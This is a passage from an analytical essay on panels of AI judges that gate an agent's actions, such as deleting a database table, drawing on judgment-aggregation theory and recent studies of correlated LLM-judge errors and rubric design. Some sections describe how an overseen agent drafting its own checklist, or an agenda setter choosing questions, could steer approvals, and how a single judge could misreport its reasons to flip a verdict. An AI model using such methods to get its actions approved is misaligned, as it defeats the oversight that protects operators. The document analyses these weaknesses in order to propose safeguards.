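In their model, each judge's vote depends on a hidden score with two parts, one common to all the judges and one specific to that judge. The judge errs when its score crosses a cutoff. Adding judges averages out the individual parts but leaves the common part unchanged. The latent correlation, ρ, is the common part's share of the score's variance. If each judge is right with probability *p*, where *p* is above one half, the error rate of an unlimited panel voting by majority is

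Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.58, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.842 and √0.58 is 0.762. Their ratio is 1.105, and Φ(−1.105) is about 0.13. The same model also gives the error rates of smaller panels.

| Judges | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, latent correlation 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
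| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 17% |
| 9 | 2% | 15% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 13% |

The value 0.58 comes from real votes by 28 models, which Li and Hai tested on 1,557 items from four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to maths problems, reviewing code and spotting common misconceptions. Each model voted four times to approve or reject each item, giving 174,384 votes in total. The average latent correlation between freely downloadable models from different families was about 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on those that didn't. When one model voted repeatedly on the same items, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority vote of three runs was hardly better than a single run.

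A latent correlation is higher than the corresponding *r*, because *r* is calculated only from whether each judge was right or wrong. For judges who are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.58 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.35. That is within the 0.33 to 0.39 that Kohli found on the three datasets, so the two studies' results are closer than they appear from the headline figures.

The 13% is an estimate for a typical pair of models. Most pairs had latent correlations between 0.24 and 0.85, which would put the minimum error rate between 4% and 18%. The minimum also depends on how the judges share errors. Suppose instead that all the judges give one common answer 35% of the time and answer independently otherwise. Two judges' errors would still have a correlation of 0.35, but a panel of unlimited size would err only when the judges gave a common answer and it was wrong, which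 is 0.35 × 0.2 = 7% of the time.

In some cases, how much the judges agree is evidence of the right answer. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an extreme example in which each judge says yes half the time whatever the truth, but the judges tend to agree when the right answer is yes and split when it is no. A method that assumes independence gets no information from these votes, but one that uses how lopsided the vote is becomes almost always right as the panel grows. The paper also proves that methods assuming independence can stay worse than the best possible rule even when every judge is better than chance. The proof concerns very large panels, and an operator would have to learn the pattern of agreement before using it.

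### How many approvals to require

Shared errors also affect how many judges should have to approve an action. Li and Hai score a threshold by the penalty

(rate of wrong rejections) + *κ* × (rate of wrong approvals)

where *κ* is the cost of a wrong approval relative to a wrong rejection, multiplied by the number of bad requests per good one. Suppose good and bad deletion requests are equally common and a wrong approval is ten times as costly, so *κ* = 10. Five judges vote on the verdict, and each is right 80% of the time on both kinds of request. Li and Hai's model gives these penalties.

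| Rule | Independent errors | Latent correlation 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve with 3 of 5 votes | 0.64 | 1.73 |
| Approve with 4 of 5 votes | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| Approve with 5 of 5 votes | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Reject every request | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the judges' errors were independent, the company should require four votes. With shared errors, the four approving judges may all have made the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A four-vote rule is then worse than rejecting everything, and the company should require all five votes.

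Requiring more approvals can make a panel's decisions worse. The best threshold is lower when wrong rejections do more harm than wrong approvals. Unanimous approval can also be weaker evidence than approval with one dissenter if judges share their errors more on bad requests than on good ones. Li and Hai give an example with nine judges in which eight approvals support a request more strongly than nine. A deletion request written to fool every model in the same way could have this effect.

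Li and Hai tested the approach by estimating the judges' error rates and correlations on half the items and choosing thresholds for the other half. They averaged the results over values of *κ* from 0.25 to 4. Simple majority voting had an average penalty of 60.25 (multiplied by 100). Choosing the threshold by cost but assuming independent errors reduced this to 52.50, and taking the correlations into account reduced it to 50.77. About four fifths of the total 15.7% improvement came from considering costs. A company that knows its costs but not its judges' correlations can therefore get most of the benefit, at least within that range of costs, though losing an irreplaceable table may well fall outside it.

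### Correlation across judges and within a judge

All these results concern one question at a time. When a panel judges several premises, its answers can be linked in two ways. Different judges can make the same mistake on one premise, for example because they all read a misleading log entry and conclude that a backup exists. One judge's answers to different premises can also be correlated, for example because its overall impression of a request influences both. Nobody seems to have directly measured how these links affect the two voting methods, so the effects have to be worked out from the model of premises and verdicts.

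The panel from the previous section has three judges of competence 0.7, and each condition holds half the time. Suppose that on each premise the judges have a 35% chance of all giving the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, and that they otherwise answer independently. On each premise, *r* is then 0.35.

| | Premise-level voting is right | Verdict-level voting is right | The methods disagree |
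|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 74.5% | 74.5% | Never |
| Three judges, independent errors | 80.7% | 80.9% | 6.6% |
| Three judges, shared errors | 78.5% | 78.5% | 2.8% |

Shared errors remove about a third of the panel's advantage over a single judge, whether it votes on reasons or on verdicts. They also make the two methods disagree less often, because the paradox occurs only when the judges split on both premises.

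The effect is greater on large panels. If judges err independently and are each right about a premise 70% of the time, an infinitely large panel that votes on the premises approves every request that meets both conditions, while one that votes on the verdict approves none. If the judges' errors on each premise instead have a latent correlation of 0.58, and errors on one premise are unrelated to errors on the other, the panel is right about each premise only 75% of the time. Premise-level voting then approves about 57% of these requests and verdict-level voting about 49%, no more than a single judge would. Much of the case for premise-level voting on large panels therefore depends on independent errors.

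Correlation between a single judge's answers has a different effect. If each of three judges accepts both premises with probability *x*, only the first with probability *y* and only the second with probability *z*, and the judges answer independently, the probability of the paradox is 6*xyz*. The more often a judge gives both premises the same answer, the smaller *y* and *z* become. If every judge always does so, *y* and *z* are zero and the two methods always give the same result.

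The table below shows the rate of disagreement for three judges of competence 0.7, depending on the correlation between a judge's own yes/no answers.

| Conditions that hold | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 13.0% | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| One | 5.6% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Neither | 2.4% | 2.2% | 1.7% |

The previous section linked each judge's errors rather than its answers, which produced slightly more disagreement when only one condition holds. This happens because a judge who gives both premises the same answer then must be wrong about one of them.

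Agreement between the two methods therefore does not show that the panel is working well. As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.4, verdict-level voting goes from wrongly approving 11% of one-condition requests to 21%, and premise-level voting goes from 17% to 21%. A judge whose answers always match across premises is in effect answering one question, so asking it about each premise separately gains nothing. An operator who sees the two methods agree on nearly every request should check whether the judges are accurate on each premise or are repeating one opinion.

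### Shared errors on separate criteria

Voting on separate criteria does not stop judges from sharing mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two specialised classifiers with three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The judges marked 5,003 submission-criterion pairs that humans had also judged. The classifiers return only a probability for each permitted answer, so one might expect them to make mistakes on different pairs from models that reason first.

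One test used 84 of the most confident mistakes that Jev, one of two classifiers, made on criteria with graded levels. The language models marked each criterion separately, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have done so, given how often each model made the same mistake on similar cases. For the other classifier, 86.5% of verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with the 48% expected from independent errors. The median of several judges' marks was never clearly more accurate than the best judge alone.

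The 96% overstates how often judges share errors in general, because it covers only Jev's most confident mistakes. Across all of Jev's errors on these criteria, the repetition rate was 9 to 34 percentage points higher than it would be if judges erred independently, depending on the material. Human raters also disagreed about many of the confident mistakes, so some may reflect debatable labels. Even so, Rao and Callison-Burch provide direct evidence that judges' errors on individual criteria are correlated, which would weaken premise-level voting.

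*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) provides the best measurement of how strongly a single judge's errors on different claims are correlated. Claude Haiku 4.5 read short science answers and decided whether each one contained each claim on a list of ten. Zhu had assembled the answers from prepared sentences, so the correct marks were known exactly. On the 180 answers with readable output, the judge's errors on different claims had an average correlation of only 0.063. The average correlation between its marks for different claims was 0.098, the same as for the correct marks.

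This suggests that links within a judge can be much weaker than links across judges, although the test used one model and an easy task. Errors still tended to cluster in the same answers. The number of errors per answer had a variance of 0.72, compared with 0.47 if each error had occurred independently. The judge also erred almost entirely by accepting claims it should have rejected. It accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. The calculations above assume that judges are equally good at approving good requests and blocking bad ones, so they would underestimate how often a judge like this approves a bad request relative to how often it blocks a good one.

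Technical failures can create a much stronger link. In *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), 13 models scored answers on several attributes, and a response that the software could not read counted as zero on every attribute. This happened in 3.4% of cases on average in one dataset, and in up to 33% for the smallest model on prompts in several languages. Zhu's figures exclude such failures, which affected 30 of the 210 answers. If a company's software recorded an unreadable response as "no" to every premise, it would count as a vote to reject, whatever the request. Software that records the response as missing, then asks again or passes the request to a person, avoids this link.

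## How can the choice of questions decide the verdict?

In the database example, the judges answered questions from the company's policy. Anyone able to change those questions could change the verdict without changing any judge's mind. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems*, defines agenda manipulation as an agenda setter changing the agenda to affect the panel's answers. The agenda setter is whoever chooses the questions, their wording or their order. For an AI panel, this could be the engineer who writes the judges' prompt or a model that generates their rubric. The theorems about agenda manipulation apply to any panel, but the evidence about AI comes from rubrics for grading written answers.

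### Choosing the level of the vote

*Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives the example of a central bank whose board decides by majority. The chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise but knows that most members disagree, so the chair replaces that question with two others.

| Question | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
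| Will prices rise? (dropped) | Yes | No | No | No (2 to 1) |
| Will the economy grow? (added) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes (2 to 1) |
| Would growth make prices rise? (added) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes (2 to 1) |

The board answers yes to both new questions, which together imply that prices will rise. The votes follow the same pattern as the database panel's. The chair has only moved the vote from the verdict to the premises.

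Under the company's rule, premise-level voting approves every deletion that verdict-level voting approves, and sometimes more. An operator who wants more deletions approved can therefore choose premise-level voting without knowing how the judges will answer.

One response is to let the judges choose whether to vote on reasons or on verdicts, as Kornhauser and Sager proposed with their metavote. But whoever describes the choice can influence it. In two experiments published in 2010, Bonnefon found that people's preference between the two methods could reverse depending on whether he framed the judgments positively or negatively, which led to large swings in the collective judgment they endorsed.

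### Choosing the premises

An agenda setter can also change the result while still having the panel vote on premises. Suppose the company asks a third question about each deletion, whether the answers on "authorised" and "reversible" match. Any two of the three answers then determine the third.

| | Authorised? | Reversible? | Do the two answers match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
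| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | No (2 to 1) |

The panel needs to vote on only two of these questions and can infer the other answer.

| Questions put to the vote | Majority answers | What the panel infers | Verdict | Whose answers these are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised, reversible | Yes, yes | They match | Approve | Judge 1's |
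| Authorised, match | Yes, no | Not reversible | Reject | Judge 2's |
| Reversible, match | Yes, no | Not authorised | Reject | Judge 3's |

With each pair of questions, the panel reaches exactly the same answers as a different judge. An agenda setter who knows the judges' views can therefore choose the questions to decide which judge's answers the panel adopts. Changing the questions doesn't look like a change of policy, because "approve if the deletion is authorised and reversible" and "approve if it is authorised and the two answers match" permit exactly the same deletions.

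In the 2006 paper, Dietrich uses the same device with a cabinet deciding on a budget deficit and education spending. He calls it logical agenda manipulation, because answering the old questions settles exactly the same propositions as answering the new ones. A matching question seems contrived for a deletion, but it would be natural in other kinds of oversight. For example, a panel might ask whether an agent said it would delete a table, whether its command deletes one, and whether the command matches what the agent said.

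This kind of manipulation is possible more often than the doctrinal paradox occurs. With three judges, it works whenever all three hold different pairs of answers and one of them would approve. If every combination of answers is equally likely, that happens in 18 of 64 cases, or 28%, compared with 9.4% for the paradox. If the judges have competence 0.7 and err independently, and each condition holds half the time, the figures are about 20% and 6.6%.

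In some of the additional cases, both standard methods reject the deletion. Suppose judge 1 accepts both premises, judge 2 accepts only "authorised" and judge 3 accepts neither. Premise-level voting rejects the deletion because "reversible" fails by two votes to one. Verdict-level voting also rejects it, because only judge 1 accepts both premises. But suppose the panel votes instead on whether the deletion is authorised and whether the two premises have the same answer. Judges 1 and 2 say yes to the first question, and judges 1 and 3 say yes to the second. The panel therefore infers that the deletion is reversible and approves it.

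The questions in each of the three pairs are logically independent, so requiring premises to be independent doesn't help to choose between the pairs. Dietrich leaves open how a group should determine its premises.

Dietrich and List repeat the warning for numerical judgments in their 2026 paper. In their example, a panel forecasts a GDP of 2,756 billion euros if its premises are GDP per worker and the number of workers. If its premises are GDP and the number of workers, it forecasts 2,900 billion and infers that each worker produces about 111,500 euros. They think the choice of premises may not matter when it is clear which variables depend on which, but warn that this may not be clear in a complex system like the economy or the climate.

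Accuracy is a reason to prefer the original questions for the database panel. A judge that is right about each condition 70% of the time is right about whether the two match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), because it must be either right about both or wrong about both. A company should therefore choose premises that its judges can check directly, such as whether a backup exists, over questions that combine several facts. This criterion is less useful when judges can check several overlapping questions equally well.

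### Splitting and merging criteria

Rubric authors often have to decide whether two requirements should be one criterion or two. If a criterion requires several things at once, splitting it makes it easier to pass, because a different majority of judges can approve each part. If any one of several things is enough, splitting the criterion makes it harder to pass. Both effects follow from the proof that premise-level voting approves more often.

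Suppose the company's rule has two conditions, "authorised" and "safe", and "safe" means reversible and inside the maintenance window. One judge objects only that the deletion is unauthorised, another only that it is irreversible, and the third only that it falls outside the window. "Safe" fails by two votes to one, so the panel rejects the deletion. If the company splits "safe" into its two parts, every condition passes by two votes to one, and the panel approves a deletion that every judge would reject, as in the earlier three-condition example.

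The opposite happens if a deletion counts as authorised when either the table's owner or an administrator ordered it. Suppose one judge believes that only the owner ordered it, another believes that only an administrator did, and the third believes that neither did. The judges would find the deletion authorised by two to one if asked a single question, but would answer no by two to one to each part if asked about the owner and the administrator separately. Someone who chooses the questions and wants approvals would therefore split criteria joined by "and" into separate questions and combine criteria joined by "or" into one.

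In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) tested how splitting criteria affects scores on medical benchmarks, using single AI graders rather than panels. One of the benchmarks, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria written by doctors. Some criteria award their points for doing "all of the following" and others for "at least one of the following". Dixit and Hosseini divided each such criterion into its parts, split its points equally among the parts and had the same grader mark the same answers again.

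Splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 percentage points in the conversations that contained them. Splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points in the affected conversations, depending on the answering model and the grader. Scores moved in the same directions as in the panel examples, but for a different reason. After the split, a single grader can give partial credit for meeting some of several requirements, and no longer gives full credit for meeting one of several alternatives. If the graders had become more lenient or stricter overall, both kinds of split would have moved scores in the same direction.

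The directions reverse for criteria that deduct points. On MentalHealthBench, 53% of the "at least one of" criteria are penalties, compared with 11% on HealthBench Professional. Splitting all the combined criteria slightly raised most models' scores on MentalHealthBench but lowered them on HealthBench Professional.

The models' rankings in the main comparisons stayed the same, so these splits might not matter much for a leaderboard. But a gate has a pass mark, and a change of a few points can push an action across it even if the actions' order stays the same. Dixit and Hosseini also point out that the original wording may be right. If a patient needs only one of three equivalent warnings, a rubric that gives a third of the points for one warning does not match what the doctor wanted.

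Merging criteria can also change the verdict when they have no logical connection. *Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation* (Alon, Falik and colleagues, 2013) studies a chair who groups independent issues into bundles, so that each judge must give one answer per bundle. In the earlier table with three criteria and a two-of-three rule, only the first criterion had a majority. If the chair puts all three to a single vote, and each judge answers yes if it accepts most of them, the bundle passes by two votes to one.

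Alon and colleagues proved that finding the best bundles can be computationally hard. But in their model with random opinions, the chair can efficiently find bundles that give it the outcome it wants on every issue, provided voters are likely enough to agree with it. If the probability of agreement is below one half, bundling can't secure the chair's preferred outcome on even one issue. Bundling also saves time, and Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, find that it generally benefits the group despite the opportunities it creates for manipulation.

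### When earlier votes bind later ones

A panel that answers questions one at a time can avoid contradicting itself by treating earlier answers as binding. *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions* (List, 2004) shows that the order of the questions can then determine the result.

List calls the procedure the priority-to-the-past rule. At each step, the panel checks whether its earlier answers imply an answer to the next question. If they do, it adopts that answer, whatever the judges think; otherwise, it votes. Under this rule, the database panel can reach three different results.

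| Order of questions | First answer | Second answer | Third answer, implied by the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised, reversible, approve | Authorised | Reversible | Approve |
| Approve, authorised, reversible | Reject | Authorised | Not reversible |
| Approve, reversible, authorised | Reject | Reversible | Not authorised |

The order of the questions affects the recorded reasons as well as the verdict. Even if the panel votes on approval first, the agenda setter can still decide whether the log gives the lack of authorisation or the lack of a backup as the reason, although a majority rejects each explanation.

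The order of votes can even override a unanimous opinion. In an example that List adapts from Pettit, three members of a government vote on whether to spend more on education, health and defence. Each member wants to increase a different two of the three budgets. All three members oppose higher taxes but agree that increasing all three budgets would require them. If they vote on taxes first, they reject a tax increase, then approve more money for education and health, and so can't increase the defence budget. If they vote on taxes last, they have already approved each budget increase by two votes to one, so the government must raise taxes against every member's wishes.

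List proved that taking the questions in two different orders can lead to opposite answers on one of them exactly when the panel's separate inclinations are inconsistent about it. That means one consistent group of the claims the panel is inclined to accept implies yes, and another implies no. List also proved that, for any agenda like the database one, no voting rule that treats judges equally and applies the same standard to every question can guarantee both an answer to every question and a result that never depends on the order.

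Requiring a large majority only partly solves the problem. In the earlier example of nine judges and a seven-vote threshold, both premises passed, but neither "approve" nor "reject" had enough votes. If the panel considers the premises first, it approves the deletion because the premises imply approval. If it considers the verdict first, it leaves the verdict open and never returns to it. The order of the questions still decides whether the panel approves the deletion, though the two orders don't produce opposite verdicts.

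The same can happen to a single judge whose inclinations are inconsistent. In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) use this to explain some framing effects, in which people decide the same problem differently depending on its presentation. They argue that the presentation changes the order in which people consider the relevant questions, and the earlier answers then constrain the later ones. A language model that answers several questions in one conversation could have the same problem if it keeps its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

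AI judges can become less accurate when their early answers limit what they check later. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) arranged a rubric's criteria as a tree, with general headings that branch into specific requirements. They edited correct answers to break known requirements and asked a judge to identify exactly which ones were broken. In one version, the judge first chose the branches that might contain a problem and then checked only those, so if it missed a problem at the heading, it never checked the requirements below. When the problems were spread across several branches, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was completely right 16.4% of the time with this method, compared with 23.9% when it checked every criterion separately. Its accuracy rose to 28.2% when it checked every criterion and could also see the headings.

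Giving priority to earlier answers is easier to defend when the later answers depend on them. A company has good reason to ask about authorisation and backups before approval, because its policy derives approval from those facts. It has no similar reason to treat a vote against approval as evidence that a backup doesn't exist.

### Three kinds of protection

Dietrich (2016) asks which voting rules would give an agenda setter none of these opportunities, assuming that each judge's opinions stay the same whatever the agenda. Language models' opinions may change with the agenda, which would give an agenda setter further ways to influence them.

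The analysis depends on what Dietrich calls the scope of an agenda, which includes every proposition that a complete set of answers settles, even if nobody asked about it. A panel that votes on "authorised" and "reversible" also settles whether to approve the deletion, whether the two answers match and whether at least one condition holds. Dietrich then defines three kinds of agenda-insensitivity.

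- **Basic:** If two agendas contain the same question, the panel gives it the same answer under both.
- **Full:** If two agendas both settle a proposition, the panel reaches the same conclusion about it under both, even if it only follows from other answers.
- **Focal:** The panel reaches the same conclusion under both agendas about every proposition in both scopes that all the judges accept, even if they accept it only by implication.

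Basic insensitivity requires the panel to aggregate answers question by question. If the answer on "reversible" depended on the judges' answers to other questions, an agenda setter could change it by adding or removing those questions. The rules for different agendas must also be compatible, meaning that when someone adds questions, the judges could answer them in at least one way that leaves all the panel's old answers unchanged. Dietrich proved that these two conditions together are equivalent to basic insensitivity.

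Full insensitivity requires the panel to decide each question in the scope separately, so its conclusion about whether to approve can depend only on which judges would approve. An earlier theorem of Dietrich's shows that full insensitivity is possible only if one judge dictates the results or the panel always gives the same answers. The theorem applies to every agenda with more than one question, not counting questions whose answer is certain.

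Focal insensitivity is weaker because it protects only what the judges agree on. If the panel always adopts a set of answers when all the judges submit that same set, focal insensitivity is equivalent to implicit consensus preservation. This condition requires the panel to respect every unanimous opinion in the scope, including opinions on questions that nobody asked.

This condition means that the panel must always adopt the complete answers of one of its judges. If it adopted a combination that no judge had submitted, it would overrule the judges' unanimous opinion that this combination is wrong. The condition doesn't make any judge a dictator, because the panel can follow a different judge in each case.

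Dietrich's main theorem shows that, on a panel of at least three judges, dictatorships are the only rules that aggregate question by question, preserve implicit consensus, and always give complete and consistent answers. This holds for every agenda except those with at most two questions and those that Dietrich calls nested. In a nested agenda, the questions form a scale on which each yes implies the next, such as whether a deletion would cost at most €1,000, at most €10,000 or at most €100,000. Majority voting works there because the judges can always be ordered by their estimates.

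The theorem covers many more agendas than earlier theorems that also end in dictatorship. One of these agendas consists of "authorised", "reversible" and "approve". Requiring a unanimous yes on each question had seemed to avoid dictatorship there. In the database example, the panel answers no to all three questions under that rule. But every judge thinks that at least one of "authorised" and "reversible" holds, so the panel's answers contradict an opinion that all its members share.

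A company could avoid the theorem by voting on only two questions, but the choice of questions would still affect the verdict. Under majority voting on any two of "authorised", "reversible" and "match", the panel's pair of answers is always one that some judge gave, so the vote respects every implicit consensus. Each question also gets the same answer whichever other question accompanies it. The choice between these pairs is therefore immune to both basic and focal manipulation, yet it determines whether the agent may delete the table. Only full insensitivity would prevent this, and it requires a dictator or a fixed answer.

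Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, examine the related requirement that equivalent framings of a problem lead to equivalent results. They consider it desirable and find reasonable rules that satisfy it, but it can prevent a panel from treating its judges equally. In the database example, changing the questions can swap the roles of the three judges' opinions, so a rule that treats both judges and framings equally has no basis for choosing any one of them. The only remaining result is that the deletion is neither authorised nor reversible, which no judge believes.

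### When a model writes the questions

Many AI panels now use criteria that a model has written or edited. *Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. et al., 2026) describes Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which splits broad criteria into narrower ones and removes those that overlap or conflict. In *PReMISE* (2026), a model identifies which groups of criteria to merge and which criteria to keep separate. *RubricHub* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to combine two rubrics into one. In each case, the model acts as an agenda setter, although the purpose is to improve the rubric and nothing suggests that the model is trying to favour a particular verdict.

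Mistakes can have the same effects as manipulation. If a model classifies "reversible" and "inside the maintenance window" as measures of safety and merges them, it changes how the panel's votes add up. If it treats them as duplicates and keeps only one, the panel no longer checks the other condition.

Missing criteria seem to be common. Qian and colleagues had a model write rubrics for tasks that already had expert criteria, and its rubrics covered only 41% to 57% of those criteria, depending on the method and on which model judged the overlap. If a company approves only actions that meet every condition, an omission is more dangerous than a bad split. A panel that never votes on whether a deletion is reversible can approve an irreversible one, even if every judge would have noticed the problem.

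Some methods also choose criteria by the results they produce. Recursive Rubric Decomposition flags criteria whose verdicts are reversed relative to those of a weaker reference model. Qian and colleagues selected revised criteria by how well they separated good sample answers from bad ones and how much two judges agreed on them. When they used only these measures, 17.8% of the selected criteria failed a check for validity on the task. A criterion can therefore do well on both measures without testing anything that matters for the task.

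The risk is greater if the overseen system can influence the criteria. Qian and colleagues mention training methods that keep updating a rubric based on the latest answers from the model being trained. This helps the rubric catch new failures, but it also lets the model's behaviour affect the questions used to judge it. A company could create the same problem by letting a coding agent draft the checklist for its own deletion request. An agent that wanted approval could then choose favourable questions and wouldn't need to lie to any judge.

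### Safeguards for rubric design

The simplest safeguard is to fix the criteria, the decision rule and the order of the questions before any request arrives. This prevents an agenda setter from choosing the questions for a particular case based on the judges' likely answers.

However, a biased rubric can still change the odds. Three judges, each with a competence of 0.7, who vote on the two original premises will wrongly approve an authorised but irreversible deletion 17% of the time. If the agenda setter replaces "reversible" with the matching question, that rate rises to 24%, and the approval rate for legitimate deletions falls from 61% to 54%. The agenda setter can therefore make both kinds of error more common without knowing anything about the individual case. Fixed criteria can also become outdated, and whoever is allowed to revise them has the same power.

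A company can limit the rubric writer's power over the verdict by requiring a reason for each premise. It could insist that every condition in its policy appears once, that each criterion concerns a fact the judges can check, and that the rubric states whether a list means "all of" or "any of". Having someone other than the person who wants the approval write the rubric would remove an obvious motive for breaking these rules. But somebody still has to decide how finely to divide the policy, and a single condition, "safe", may be as reasonable as two, "reversible" and "inside the window".

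Automated checks are not reliable enough to settle which criteria are badly divided. Dixit and Hosseini asked five models which criteria in HealthBench Professional combined requirements that a grader should score separately. The models flagged between 11.4% and 29.6% of them and often disagreed about which ones. The same models agreed closely when they marked answers against the criteria, so close agreement in marking doesn't imply that models agree on how the criteria should be divided.

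Another safeguard is to test whether equivalent questions lead to the same verdict. This takes little extra work for the database panel, because the judges' answers on "authorised" and "reversible" determine what they would say about the match. The company's software could calculate the verdict for all three pairs of questions and escalate the request to a person if the verdicts differ.

With three judges of competence 0.7, and each condition holding half the time, this test would escalate about 20% of requests. The panel would still wrongly decide about 13% of all requests without escalating them, compared with 19% under ordinary premise-level voting. The test misses these errors because judges who agree on a wrong answer produce the same verdict however the company divides the questions. Longer rubrics also have far too many equivalent sets of questions to test them all, so somebody has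 to choose which to try.

Testing different wordings has a similar weakness if the company only checks whether the judges agree. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model divided rubrics from three datasets into 75 smaller criteria and clarified selected passages, using the verdicts of a panel of judges. The clearer rubrics increased agreement among the AI judges but not their agreement with humans. A company therefore needs some cases with known answers, including actions it should have blocked, to tell whether a new wording is better or just leads the judges to make the same mistake.

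Combining several independently written rubrics can reduce the risk of leaving something out. *Rubricon* (2026) tested this by pooling five model-written drafts for each task. The correlation with results from human rubrics rose from 0.364, for the single draft the system selected as best, to 0.402. But the average number of criteria rose from 20.6 to 103.2, and the pooled rubric kept any duplicates. A duplicate gives a requirement extra weight in a score. If an action must meet every criterion, a duplicate also gives the judges another chance to reject a good action by mistake. Adding missing criteria and removing poor ones gave a higher correlation, 0.428, with an average of only 32.3 criteria. This method again relies on an editor to decide what to keep, so a company would need to record the deleted criteria as well as the final list for anyone to be able to check the editor's choices.

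## Can one judge change the verdict by misreporting its reasons?

A judge can sometimes change the verdict by misreporting its answers, much as an agenda setter can by changing the questions. In the database example, judge 2 finds the deletion authorised but irreversible, so it favours rejection. Under premise-level voting the panel approves, because the other two judges both accept "reversible". Judge 2 can't win the vote on reversibility, but it can make the authorisation condition fail by voting, against its own view, that nobody authorised the deletion.

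| Judge 2's answers | Panel on "authorised" | Panel on "reversible" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (authorised, not reversible) | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Approve |
| Dishonest (not authorised, not reversible) | No (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Reject |

Under verdict-level voting, judge 2 gains nothing by lying. Judges 2 and 3 both vote to reject the deletion, so the panel rejects it. Judge 1 is outvoted, but its only alternative is to vote for the verdict it opposes.

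### Opportunities and motives

The standard analysis is Dietrich and List's *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation* (2007). By their definition, a judge can manipulate the panel's answer to a question if the panel would disagree with the judge when the judge reports honestly, but would agree if the judge submitted some other set of answers. This definition covers only opportunities to manipulate, which depend only on the voting rule. Whether a judge has a motive to manipulate depends on what it cares about, so Dietrich and List treat that separately, as strategy-proofness.

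Judge 2's lie succeeds if the judge is outcome-oriented, meaning that it cares only about the verdict. If judge 2 is instead reason-oriented, it wants the panel's answers on the premises to match its own, and the lie works against it. Before the lie, the panel agreed with judge 2 about the authorisation. Afterwards the panel disagrees with it about both premises, finding the deletion reversible but unauthorised. Premise-level voting is therefore strategy-proof only for reason-oriented judges. Verdict-level voting is less vulnerable because judges report only their verdicts.

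Under the company's rule, a judge can get the verdict it wants by lying only when the two methods would disagree. If most judges would approve the deletion, both premises pass whatever the objectors say. If an honest vote on the premises rejects the deletion, a judge who wants it approved has already voted yes on both premises. The remaining case is the doctrinal paradox, where both premises pass but most judges would reject the deletion. On a panel of three, either objector can then reverse the verdict alone by voting against a premise it accepts. On a larger panel, a single objector can do so only if a premise it accepts passes by one vote.

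Hiding the other judges' votes doesn't remove the incentive to misreport, because a judge doesn't need to know them. However the others vote, a judge who wants a rejection never makes it less likely by answering no to both premises, and one who wants an approval never makes it less likely by answering yes to both. Secrecy would help more under a rule such as "approve if the two scanners agree", where a yes on one scanner can favor approval or rejection, depending on the panel's answer about the other.

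If all the judges are outcome-oriented and answer in this way, each premise receives exactly as many yes votes as there are judges who would approve, so the panel reaches the same verdict as it would by voting on the verdict directly. Dietrich and List call the two methods strategically equivalent for such judges. They describe this result as surprising because researchers have treated the methods as opposites.

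The records differ even though the verdicts are the same. In the database example, judges 2 and 3 would each answer no to both questions, so the log would show the deletion as neither authorised nor reversible, which no judge believes. The company would also lose the accuracy that premise-level voting offers on larger panels.

### Can a different rule remove the opportunity?

For yes/no questions, Dietrich and List proved that a voting rule offers no opportunities for manipulation exactly when it decides each question only from the judges' answers to that question, and extra support for an answer never makes that answer lose. Premise-level voting fails this test because its verdict depends on answers to other questions. Verdict-level voting passes, but it leaves the premises undecided.

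On many agendas, no reasonable question-by-question rule can guarantee consistent answers. It follows that, for a large class of agendas, only a dictatorship can be immune to manipulation while always giving complete and consistent answers that aren't fixed in advance. The result resembles the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s, which shows that reasonable elections with three or more candidates sometimes reward voters for misstating their preferences.

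Dietrich and List apply the theorem to a university committee that grants tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. In their example, the committee's members also judge whether that rule is correct. A company that fixes such a rule in advance can also use the earlier voting rule, which answers yes to a question only if every judge does. Under that voting rule, judge 2 gains nothing by misreporting.

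A judge can manipulate numerical estimates more subtly, by moving the panel's estimate part of the way towards its own. Suppose three judges put the loss from a deletion at €10,000, €20,000 and €60,000. The average is €30,000, but the third judge can raise it to €60,000 by reporting €150,000. The same exaggeration leaves the median at €20,000.

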